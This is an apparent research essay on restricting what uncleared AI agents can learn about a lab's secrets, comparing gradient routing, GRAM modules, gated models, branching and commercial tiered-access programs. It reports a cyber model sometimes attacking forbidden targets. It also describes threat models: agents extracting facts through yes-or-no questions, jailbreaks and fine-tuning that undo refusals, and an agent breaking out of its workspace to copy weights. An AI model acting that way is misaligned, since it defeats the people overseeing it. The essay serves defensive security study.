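Restricting access to documents protects the facts stored in them, but once a cleared agent reads them, the facts also appear in its prompt, its notes and perhaps its code. Another agent may read those notes, or the laboratory may train its next model on them, which would put the secret back into the weights. Everything a cleared agent writes after opening a secret file therefore needs the same restrictions as the file, at least until someone checks it. A cleared branch creates the same problem, since it can state the facts in any reply, but with documents the software at least has a record of which sessions contained which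 facts.

The files are also easier to read than weights. Someone who steals the files gets all 40 facts in plain language, whereas someone who steals a cleared branch still has to question it and may get wrong answers. The laboratory can use familiar protections such as encrypting the files and logging every access, but the files are still easy to understand once decrypted.

The main loss is in how well the model uses the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' test shows that a model can answer questions about an unfamiliar subject when the text it is given contains the answer, but not that it can combine a hundred scattered findings or notice that one of them matters when nobody has asked about it. A search tool finds documents that resemble the question, and an agent debugging a training run may not know to search for a failed experiment from last year. Training can build such connections into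 the weights, though it is uncertain how well this works for facts added late.

For 40 short facts, this loss is small, because the software can put all of them into every cleared prompt without searching. The loss grows when the secret is a large body of code, thousands of experiment reports, or a skill that nobody has written down. A cleared branch is more useful in those cases, and the laboratory can still keep the most sensitive figures out of it and supply them as documents.

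## One training run with removable parts

A laboratory with one secret project needs two models, one for the cleared team and one for everybody else. With four secret projects and people cleared for different combinations, it might need 16. Training each one from scratch on its own filtered data would be far too expensive. Branching from a clean base model costs less, but adapters for different projects tend to work badly together. A third approach is to train one model on everything and collect what it learns about each project in a removable module, a set of weights that the laboratory can delete while keeping the rest.

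### Choosing which weights learn from which documents

Training works through the data in batches and, after each one, changes every weight slightly in the direction that its gradient indicates. What the model learns from a document therefore spreads over the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, confine it to weights chosen beforehand. In simplified form, a batch z changes the weight θⱼ as follows:

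θⱼ ← θⱼ − η × mⱼ(z) × gⱼ

Here gⱼ is the gradient, η sets the size of each change, and mⱼ(z) is a mask that the developer sets according to the batch's label. In ordinary training the mask is 1 everywhere. For a batch about the secret method, the developer can set it to 1 for the module's weights and 0 for the rest. The model still uses the other weights to predict the text, but the batch doesn't change them.

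Cloud and colleagues tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove what it had learned from stories about forests and trees. When some of those stories lacked labels, deleting the module removed more than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after the researchers fine-tuned the model on 64 of the unwanted stories. However, the model also performed worse on all the other stories. When every story had a label, filtering withstood fine-tuning best.

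The method depends on labels but also copes well with unlabelled stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Once the module has learned about forests from labelled stories, it also helps predict unlabelled stories about forests. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest of the network learns less about forests.

They also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights, by routing only 20 words and word fragments such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the chosen weights damaged predictions of general text as badly as predictions of biology. After a brief repair on general text and some retraining on two biology documents, the loss on biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. The increase on biology was almost as large when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words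 and fragments, so the deleted weights had absorbed related knowledge too. A laboratory would still want a method that separates virology from general knowledge more cleanly.

### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues developed the idea into gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which they designed for access control. In each layer of an ordinary model they put several small groups of neurons beside the main group. The main group is the core, and each small group belongs to one restricted subject. The output of this part of the layer is:

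h′ = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

- h is the row of numbers that enters the neurons, and h′ is the row that leaves them.
- E₁ is the core, and E₂ to Eₙ are the modules.
- Each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ = 1.

For someone cleared only for virology, the software, rather than any part of the model, would set the virology module's m to 1 and leave m at 0 for the other modules.

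The label on each batch determines which parts take part in training:

| Batch | Parts switched on | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module with probability q | Everything switched on |
| Text on a restricted subject | The core and that subject's module | The module always, the core with probability p |
| Text without a label | The core and every module | Everything |

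A higher p lets the core learn more from restricted text, which improves the whole model but leaves more restricted knowledge in the core after the module is deleted. A higher q helps the core adapt to running with a module attached.

The large shared core matters a great deal. An older design called DEMix gives each subject its own full set of neurons with no common core, so each set has to learn basic language from a small share of the data. DEMix did very badly in Roland and colleagues' tests.

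### A measure of what remains

Loss is hard to interpret directly, because the same reduction takes far more computing late in training than early on. Roland and colleagues convert it into a compute ratio. They compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data:

compute ratio = (steps the baseline needs to reach the tested model's loss) / (steps in the baseline's full training)

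Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers falls to 2.3 at step 4,000 and 2.0 by the end. A model that finishes with a loss of 2.3 on those papers has a compute ratio of 0.4, and one that finishes at 2.0 has a ratio of 1.

Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English, so even a model trained on no virology papers scores well above zero. A ratio of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the model has learned 40% of virology. The useful comparison is with a model trained on filtered data.

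In a test on simple stories, Roland and colleagues made four of 48 topics removable, including alien encounters and deadlines. The table gives average compute ratios. MaxEnt, the unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted topics.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
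| Filtering, with separate models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a clean base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM stayed within about 0.02 of filtering on every measure. The adapters left less knowledge of the removed topics, but their base model was also worse at stories in general. Light fine-tuning undid nearly all of the unlearning.

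These results are for particular values of p and q. When Roland and colleagues raised p from 0 to 1 in the same test, the ratio for permitted topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. They suggest setting p between 0.3 and 0.5 and q between 0.2 and 0.5.

At those settings, GRAM doesn't meet the strict standard for keeping a secret from uncleared users. If p is 0.5, half the batches about the secret project also change the core, so the core's weights depend on the secret even after the laboratory deletes the module. If p and q were both zero and every document were correctly labelled, the secret text would never influence the core, and deleting the module would have the same result as filtering that text out of the training data. But cleared users would get a model that handles general text less well. With q at zero and p at 0.3, the core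 scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off, but only 0.87 with one switched on, because it had never been trained on general text with a module on.

### Five models for the price of one

The main test used the subjects from the branching experiment: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code because it is rare compared with the languages in the general data. The core model had 800 million weights, and each module added 49 million. Roland and colleagues set p to 0.5 and q to 0.2.

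The comparison used five filtered models, one with general knowledge only and four that each added one subject. A single GRAM run produced a model that closely matched all five on general text, permitted subjects and withheld subjects, with a fifth of the training compute. With its virology module on, the model scored about 0.98 on virology.

The researchers then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 512 passages from a withheld subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while the unlearned models recovered most of what they had lost. This attack was weak, though. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used nearly 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

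Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and withholding the other subjects. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size, and with both methods the larger models retained relatively less of the withheld subjects. They suspect that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning general language, while a large model also learns things that only the specialist papers contain. If so, withholding those papers has a greater effect on larger models.

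The evidence is thinner at the top of that range, where each of the two largest sizes had only one run. The virology result at 5 billion weights was also out of line with the trend, which the researchers attribute to how they summed gradients. To save memory, they split each large batch into pieces and summed the pieces' gradients before changing any weights. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text could get into a module's sum. At 5 billion weights they kept the sums separate, and the module learned more than they had intended. In a check at 200 million weights, keeping the sums separate raised the ratio for permitted subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio for withheld ones.

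### When half the labels are missing

A laboratory can label most documents by project, but it will miss some. Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by training a model with 400 million weights with half the labels hidden, after resizing the core and modules to suit. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so their shared weights learned the restricted subjects from it. Both ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on withheld subjects. GRAM ended at 0.60, though its general ability was slightly lower (0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering).

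This is the best argument for GRAM over filtering, and absorption probably explains it. But the researchers split each subject's data into labelled and unlabelled halves, so the module had probably seen plenty of labelled text similar to the unlabelled text. The laboratory's stray documents would look different. A module trained on project reports may not absorb a storage log, even if someone could calculate the data mix from it by simple division. Each unlabelled batch also updates the core, so no particular fact is guaranteed to stay out of it.

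Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put a number on how much gets through. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with the Spanish confined to removable weights, and hid the labels on 144 million Spanish tokens. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore:

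965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights. An average like this is reassuring for a language, which takes a lot of text to learn, but less reassuring for a single percentage that appears in hundreds of stray logs.

### Modules or adapters

LoRA adapters on a clean base did almost as well as GRAM when every document had a label and each user needed only one subject. They also required the same amount of training compute. AdapterSwap and Permissioned LLMs also control access by choosing which adapters a user's request may use.

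GRAM's other clear advantage is in combining subjects. Its virology score stayed the same when all four modules were on, whereas adapters generally got worse together. Four modules therefore give 16 usable combinations from one run, which suits a laboratory whose staff work on overlapping projects. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM combines subjects better. In a model with 100 million weights, using adapters in GRAM and modules in the adapter method hardly changed the results, so the shape of the extra weights doesn't seem to explain the differences between the two methods. The results depended on whether the parts trained together from the start.

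The number of modules can also grow. With 20 removable story topics instead of four, the ratios for permitted topics stayed near 0.9. Those for removed topics rose somewhat, probably because each topic had less text of its own.

Training everything together is also GRAM's main practical drawback. If the laboratory works out its method after finishing its main model, it can't add a GRAM module without pretraining again, but it can train an adapter straight away. Nobody has shown that GRAM works in a model as large as the leading ones, or that the separation survives the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Roland and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and add that building GRAM into a production system would take considerable effort. Their results, which measure only text prediction, don't show whether a model with its module deleted still picks the right data mix over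 a wrong one.

### Strict separation can spoil the cleared model

Shilov and colleagues tested a stricter separation in a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology update only these weights. For some articles that are clearly not about biology, the method sets the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other articles train the model normally.

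After deletion, the model had less biology knowledge than one trained without biology articles, and also less than one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore it to the level of an ordinary model. Restoring the model filtered for all four subjects took the same amount, and restoring the one filtered only for biology took 85 million, but restoring a model that had undergone unlearning took only 13 million. On general topics, the method wasted about 5% of the training compute.

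The trouble was in the full model, the one a cleared team would use. Because biology articles could update so few weights, it learned biology poorly. Shilov and colleagues then loosened the masking and reserved more neurons. The table shows how much of the ordinary model's training compute would produce the same skill at biology:

| Training method | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
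| Strict masking | 15% | 1% |
| Looser masking | 70% | 12% |
| Filtering out biology articles | No module to delete | 5% |

The looser version gives cleared users a much better model, but it leaves more biology knowledge in everyone else's model than filtering does. A developer faces the same choice when setting p in GRAM. The developer has to decide how much of the cleared team's benefit from the secret to give up so that less of the secret remains in the model other users get.

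### From whole subjects to single facts

GRAM's modules each learned from about 40 million tokens, while the laboratory's 40 facts fill a couple of pages. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) came closer to the smaller scale by training a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia so that each of about six million articles could be removed separately.

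Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, a random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks 100 neurons from the pool, and only these and the shared neurons are active while the model trains on that article. The shared neurons can also learn the article's facts, but updates from every other article disturb them. The 100 chosen neurons face much less interference and learn the facts sooner, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct.

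The researchers then switched off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article instead. They compared the probability of the right answer with that of plausible wrong answers, which would reveal even a slight preference for the right one. The model lost most of the facts found only in that article but kept those that other articles shared. On average, it closely matched a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the facts they were meant to remove.

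This suggests that a module can hold a small body of facts, but permanently deleting one is awkward. Each pool neuron serves about 6,000,000 × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000 articles, so erasing one article's neurons slightly affects many others. The laboratory could avoid this by reserving some neurons only for the secret project, as GRAM does. It would also have to define the project before training begins, because the method can remove only the sources that the developer marked in advance.

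### Adding a module to a finished model

Two other designs start from an existing model. Both use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several groups of neurons, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) was designed to let organisations benefit from each other's data without sharing it. It starts from a public model with 7 billion weights. Each data owner copies the public model's neurons and trains the copy, called an expert, on private text alongside the frozen public weights. Because every expert trains with the same frozen weights, experts that have never trained together can still be combined into one model. The finished model had eight experts and 37 billion weights.

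Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. In their final results, the gain is smaller, about 24%, with the average score over 31 tasks rising from 42.4 to 52.4. That score is 10.1% higher than the score from the best earlier way of merging the experts. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

The frozen public weights are the most useful feature for secrecy. They never learn from private text, so removing an expert and its part of the router removes everything the model learned from that owner's data. This no longer holds if an owner takes the optional step of improving the router by training all its entries on public documents chosen to resemble the private ones. The choice of documents depends on the private data, so the entries that remain after removal would depend on it too.

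An expert can leak its training data while it is included in the model. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and counted how often it reproduced the rest almost exactly. The rate was 0.7% with the mathematics expert included, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had never seen the data.

FlexOlmo helps when the public model has not learned the hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, which is meant to move knowledge a model has already learned into new experts that can be deleted. REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text activates much more often than general text does. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones. The developer then deletes the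 new experts and applies a light round of unlearning to the remaining model.

Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, answered 80.8% of hazardous biology questions correctly with the new experts and 32.4% without them. Guessing would score 25%. The MMLU score fell by about 3 points. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the new experts held what the model needed to answer the questions.

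In another model, Intern-S2, however, deleting the experts lowered accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the unlearning step lowered it to 29.6%. Much of the knowledge was therefore still outside the removable part and was only suppressed, in a way that fine-tuning tends to reverse.

Jin and colleagues did test further training. After 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, Qwen3.5 without the new experts scored 42.8%, while the best unlearned model had gone from 44.1% back up to 78.3%. However, the new experts were removed only after this training, so they could have absorbed anything related to biology. An uncleared agent fine-tuning the released version would train it without those experts, on data of its own choosing. The result is encouraging for a developer's routine updates, but it doesn't show that the released model withstands an attacker.

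### Deleted or switched off

The laboratory can withhold a module from uncleared users either by deleting the module's weights from every file and machine those users can reach, or by keeping one complete model on a server and switching the module on only for some requests.

Deletion produces a separate variant that contains only the core, so that is all anyone who steals or fine-tunes its weights has to work with. How closely this variant resembles a model that never learned the secret depends on how well training kept the secret out of the core.

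Switching puts the gate outside the model. The server looks up who is asking and sets each m in the layer equation before the model reads the prompt. Even if an uncleared agent claims to be the head of research, supplies the start of an answer or tries a million strings of gibberish, the module's weights take no part in the calculation. Access therefore doesn't depend on a learned refusal that a prompt could overcome. The check can also be small enough to test completely, as Anderson's reference monitor had to be. Prompts can still extract anything that leaked into the core, as they can after deletion.

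But one wrong setting can now expose the secret to any request, so mistakes in the server matter much more. A server handling many requests at once might attach the wrong user's permissions to one of them. Servers also save time by storing the intermediate results for a prompt's opening and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way. If the stored results came from a cleared session, an uncleared agent's reply could depend on the secret even though the module was off for its own request.

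A fault that left a module slightly on would leak a little of its knowledge to every user, and it might be hard to notice because ordinary replies would not look strange. Roland and colleagues tried settings between 0 and 1 and found that knowledge of the subject rose steadily with the setting, while performance on general text stayed the same.

Theft is the larger danger, because anyone who copies the complete file can switch on every module without a key, a jailbreak or fine-tuning. With a Tiered Language Model, the thief would at least have to work out which weights to swap. An agent could obtain the complete file by breaking out of its workspace and reaching the serving machines, or by using a fine-tuning service that returns a copy of the whole model. The fine-tuning service therefore needs the same permission check as the chat interface.

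The laboratory can use both methods. It can delete the modules from the model that its thousands of uncleared agents use, and switch between modules only on a smaller, better-guarded system for people cleared for at least one project. A switching error there might expose one team's facts to another team, but not to the uncleared agents, because their model doesn't contain the modules.

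## What each design costs, and what AI companies do

In experiments so far, variants that never learned the secret have done better than a single gated model, so the arguments for the gated model are mostly about cost and convenience. Liu and colleagues accept that an organisation could give qualified professionals one version of a model and everybody else a more restricted one, but they object that the developer would have to train and maintain every version. The developer would also have to align each version (train it to behave as intended), first with general standards of safety and helpfulness and then with the needs and regulations of a particular group of users.

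They also reject putting a filter around a model that has all the public and private knowledge. A model that isn't told who is asking mixes the two kinds in the same reply, so the filter may find nothing it can release. For example, if four in five draft replies mentioned something secret, a filter choosing among four drafts would have nothing to release 41% of the time (0.8⁴), even when public knowledge was enough to answer the question.

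Saha and colleagues consider two models, one trained to follow instructions and the other also trained to refuse unsafe requests, with ordinary software sending each user to the right one. They call this cumbersome because it takes separate training runs and datasets, and more storage and computing. Lightweight fine-tuning methods would reduce only some of these demands. They add that users could still jailbreak the restricted model, so it would need other safeguards.

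The objection is correct for the two models they describe. Both hold the same knowledge and the restricted one has only learned to refuse, so the second set of weights protects the secret no better than a gate would. The objection doesn't apply to a variant trained without the secret, because a jailbreak can only extract what the weights contain. It applies in part to a model whose module the developer has deleted, since some of the secret may have leaked into the core.

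### Counting the training runs

The cost of separate variants depends on how many the laboratory needs and how it makes them. A user may or may not have clearance for each secret project, so k independent projects allow 2ᵏ combinations, which is 16 for four projects and 1,024 for ten. The laboratory needs a variant only for each combination that somebody has, so it needs at most 30 variants for 30 cleared people. If clearance goes by rank, with each level including those below it, k projects need only k + 1 variants.

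The training costs can be compared with a few symbols:

- C is the cost of pretraining one model.
- N is the number of variants, including the one for uncleared users.
- a is the cost of aligning one model after pretraining.
- b is the cost of teaching one branch its secrets.
- m is the extra cost of building removable modules into the pretraining run, as a share of C.
- g is the cost of training a gate for one project.

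Suppose C is $100 million, a is $5 million, b and g are $1 million each, and m is 5%. These are round numbers for illustration, and the small ones are probably too high. Roland and colleagues trained each branch on specialist text amounting to 0.25% of their base model's general text, and Saha and colleagues' entire study took about $1,700 of OpenAI's services and 100 hours of graphics-processor time.

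| Design | Training cost | One project, N = 2 | Four projects, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full training for each variant | N(C + a) | $210 million | $1,680 million |
| One base with branches | C + (N − 1)b + Na | $111 million | $195 million |
| One run with removable modules | (1 + m)C + a | $110 million | $110 million |
| One gated model | C + a + kg | $106 million | $109 million |

Full retraining is clearly too expensive for a laboratory with several projects. But for the laboratory with one secret method, a clean base and one branch cost only $5 million more than a gate, or about 5%. Most of the difference is the second round of alignment. This estimate may be too high, because a team that taught 40 facts to a finished model wouldn't repeat all of its alignment, though it would have to check that the model still behaved as intended.

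With four projects and every combination in use, branching costs $86 million more than a gate, and each later revision repeats part of that. If the laboratory realigns its models between pretraining runs, a revision costs $95 million for 16 branched variants and $9 million for the gated model. Liu and colleagues' argument about upkeep is strongest in this case. However, Roland and colleagues got five models for the price of one from a single modular run, and such a run costs about as much as the gate no matter how many combinations people need. That estimate assumes that one round of alignment is enough for all the combinations and that the modules stay separate through it, which nobody has shown.

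The table leaves out testing because using a single model saves little of it. A gated model has to behave correctly for all 16 sets of permissions, so the developer must test each one and also try to get past the gate.

For a short secret, documents cost far less than any of these. Forty facts come to perhaps 1,500 tokens. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens, and at that price the facts would add 1.5 cents to each prompt. A team that sent 30 prompts an hour, day and night, would pay about $3,900 a year for them.

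### Keeping rarely used models running

Before a model can answer anything, it has to sit in the memory of expensive chips, which cost nearly as much idle as busy. If variant i gets rᵢ requests an hour and one server can handle R, the laboratory needs this many servers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

servers = Σᵢ ⌈rᵢ / R⌉

Suppose R is 1,000, and each hour uncleared agents send 49,500 requests and each restricted variant receives 30. A gated model could serve everybody from 50 servers. One restricted variant requires a 51st server, which is idle 97% of the time. Fifteen restricted variants require 15 extra servers, which raises the bill by 30% to handle less than 1% of the requests.

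Adapters avoid most of this waste, because all 15 could share one copy of the base model on one extra server. They also need little storage. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* reports that an adapter about 1% the size of the model roughly matched the keyed arrangement's performance. It also argues that attaching adapters to a running model complicates the system, and that distributing them securely becomes impractical as models and the number of tiers grow. Secure distribution is a problem for a company that sends files to outside users, but much less so for a laboratory that runs everything itself.

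Gates also require extra computation. sudoLLM must run a second language model, with 7 billion weights in the main experiments, to reword every question before it reaches the large model, even questions that have nothing to do with a secret.

### Refusals, new keys and one large breach

A gated model sometimes refuses cleared users. When Saha and colleagues trained GPT-4o to respond to their hidden change of wording, it refused cleared users on 15.2% of the questions in a legal test and 5.4% of those in a medical exam. A version fine-tuned on the original wording answered them all. The researchers prefer a model that refuses when in doubt, which is sensible for security, but the cleared team would lose some answers it should get. Role-aware models also wrongly refuse some requests, and they wrongly grant others. A separate branch for the cleared team does not need to refuse its users.

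After a leak, the laboratory has to retrain the gate for a new key, but the damage from the leak matters far more and can easily outweigh the savings in training. Suppose losing one project's secrets would cost the laboratory $100 million. With one project, the gate saves $5 million compared with a branch, so it is worth having only if it raises the chance of a leak by less than 5 percentage points.

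Putting four projects into one gated model means that a single breach could expose $400 million worth of secrets. If the alternative is 16 branched variants, the gate saves $86 million, so it is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a breach by less than 21.5 percentage points. If the alternative is a modular run, the gate saves only $1 million, and the limit falls to a quarter of a percentage point. A learned refusal is unlikely to be that reliable when thousands of agents can question the model all day. The comparison heavily favours modules, provided that they keep the secrets out of the core.

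### Proposals for verified users

Most public work on giving users different permissions concerns dangerous skills. Wybitul starts from questions that are harmless from one person and worrying from another, such as which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A model can't tell from the wording alone which kind of person is asking. He proposes that models refuse such questions by default and that users unlock whole categories of knowledge by proving who they are. In his biology example, anyone can ask about basic facts, but users must pass an identity check to ask about gene-editing protocols and hold a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins.

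This is partly a defence against decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden request into a series of innocent-looking questions. Requiring a credential for the whole category stops such an attack even when each question would pass if judged separately. The laboratory has a similar problem with agents that extract a figure through yes-or-no questions.

Wybitul argues that the inconvenience would be small. He puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user, and estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The laboratory should expect a higher share, because its agents work on model training and would constantly run into a restriction on that subject.

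He considers three ways to build the system. Separate models would be robust, but he calls them impractical because a provider might need dozens. Classifiers that read the model's output already work, but they are often weaker than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference. He proposes a model with expert modules that switch on when a question needs their knowledge. Software outside the model would detect that the virology module had switched on, check the user's permissions and stop the reply if the user lacked access. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose access to its knowledge.

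Wybitul presents this as an untested idea. GRAM, which came later, doesn't rely on the model to recognise the subject, because software sets the modules for each user.

Differential access is a wider strategy for deciding who should get a model's cybersecurity skills. It aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers, so a developer weighs what defenders would lose without a model as well as what attackers might do with it. The developer can promote low-risk skills widely, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and monitoring, or deny the most dangerous ones to everyone except a few chosen defenders. The choice depends on how well an organisation could protect the model and how many other people rely on that organisation's security.

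The argument for sharing is that refusing everybody can leave defenders worse off. Attackers may steal a model, build their own or use a slightly less capable open one, while defenders who obey the rules get nothing. This argument is weaker for research secrets. A hospital may be safer if more defenders can find flaws in its software, but a secret training method loses value with each person who learns it.

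Under the strictest version of differential access, a developer could run a powerful model itself and give customers only the results, such as a report on the weaknesses in their networks. Similarly, the laboratory could have the cleared team train models for other projects. The uncleared agents would then benefit from the secret method without reading about it, although they might learn something about it from the finished models.

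### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide access

Companies now run tiers like these for cybersecurity. Some tiers give verified users different weights, while others give them the same model with fewer safeguards around it.

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its main coding model. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to detect suspicious activity. Users who verified their identity faced fewer restrictions, and those in an invitation-only tier could get more permissive models.

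In April OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), all approved customers would get "versions of existing models" with less friction from safeguards. It is unclear from that wording whether these versions had different weights. Customers in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which did have different weights because OpenAI had fine-tuned it to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code.

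The division is clearer in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the guardrails that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of Sol.

OpenAI tested how often each one would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal guardrails and 2.0% without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. So for these requests, nearly all the restriction came from Sol's learned refusals, and OpenAI had to change the weights to lift it. The test is weak evidence about routine defensive work, where the guardrails may have been the main obstacle.

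Saha and colleagues' objection applies fully to this pair, because the public model still has the underlying skill. Sol with Daybreak Blue access even beat GPT-5.6-Cyber at turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack within the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

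Those results also show some of the upkeep that Liu and colleagues warned about. A specialised version can get worse at part of its job, and OpenAI had to assess separately how dangerous this one was. It has also had to make a new version for each model generation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) counts the November release as the company's fourth cyber model of the year. OpenAI evidently finds the expense worthwhile, although it is paying for one extra variant at a time, not 16.

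GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. In a test with easy but forbidden targets nearby, it attacked a forbidden target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found GPT-6 Cyber's skills broadly comparable to Astra's, but better on long tasks with many steps. By default, even approved customers must connect from approved networks.

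OpenAI also uses something close to a role signal. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so the same weights behave differently depending on who is asking. The overview doesn't explain how the flag reaches the model or how well the stricter behaviour resists attempts to get around it.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use, and has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Mythos 5 is for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and has some of these safeguards lifted.

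Anthropic can also remove the safeguards separately. When it launched the two models, it planned a program for biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards from Fable 5 but keep the cybersecurity ones. Two independent permissions give four combinations, and Anthropic can offer all four with one set of weights by switching classifiers instead of training variants. This avoids the 2ᵏ problem, but every combination still relies on the classifiers to catch what users shouldn't get.

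When a classifier stops a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is told. This addresses much of Liu and colleagues' complaint that filters leave people with no answer. Anthropic reported in June that the fallback happened in less than 5% of sessions, though harmless requests sometimes triggered it. The laboratory could likewise have a clean variant answer any question that came close to the 40 facts. But unlike Anthropic's fallback, which is a weaker model, the clean variant would be almost as strong as the cleared one, so it might as well answer all the uncleared agents' questions.

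In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers for security professionals. Each includes the company's most capable models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the program offers less blocking by classifiers. This suggests that users get the same models with different safeguards, although models with the same name could have different weights. Google also gave vetted defenders early access to Gemini 4 Argon, but it is unclear from Riley's report whether they got different weights or safeguards from later users.

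| Access | Weights | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all approved customers (April) | Undisclosed | Less friction |
| OpenAI, highest tiers with GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fine-tuned version | Fewer learned refusals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue with GPT-5.6 Sol | Same model as the public | System guardrails removed |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Further trained version | Reduced, with fewer learned refusals |
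| OpenAI, high-risk users of Astra | Same model, trained to respond to a flag | More refusals |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Same underlying model as Fable 5 | Some classifiers lifted |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Same named models across tiers | Reduced blocking |
| Google, early access to Gemini 4 Argon | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Dangerous skills and research secrets

These programs show that companies can verify thousands of users and give each one the right model or safeguards, and that they are willing to train separate weights when a learned refusal hinders cleared users. They are much weaker evidence that a company could hide 40 facts in a model that everyone uses.

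The tiers restrict skills that OpenAI's and Anthropic's general models already have, and the companies can tolerate some failures. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch misuse before it spreads. That goal is reasonable for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps, but a data mix can leak in a single answer.

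Commercial customers also have less access than the laboratory's agents. They mostly send prompts, through accounts that the company can monitor and close. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and Anthropic keeps all traffic with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A laboratory could monitor its own agents at least as closely, but monitoring prompts wouldn't protect a gated model from an agent whose job includes fine-tuning it.

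OpenAI's measures for its own staff and systems are closer to the laboratory's situation. Before releasing Astra, it introduced stricter isolation, encrypted the model's saved weights, and began monitoring everything its internal agents do, including their written reasoning. These measures make it harder to steal a model and easier to notice an agent asking for things it shouldn't, but they don't determine what an agent can learn from a model it has permission to use.
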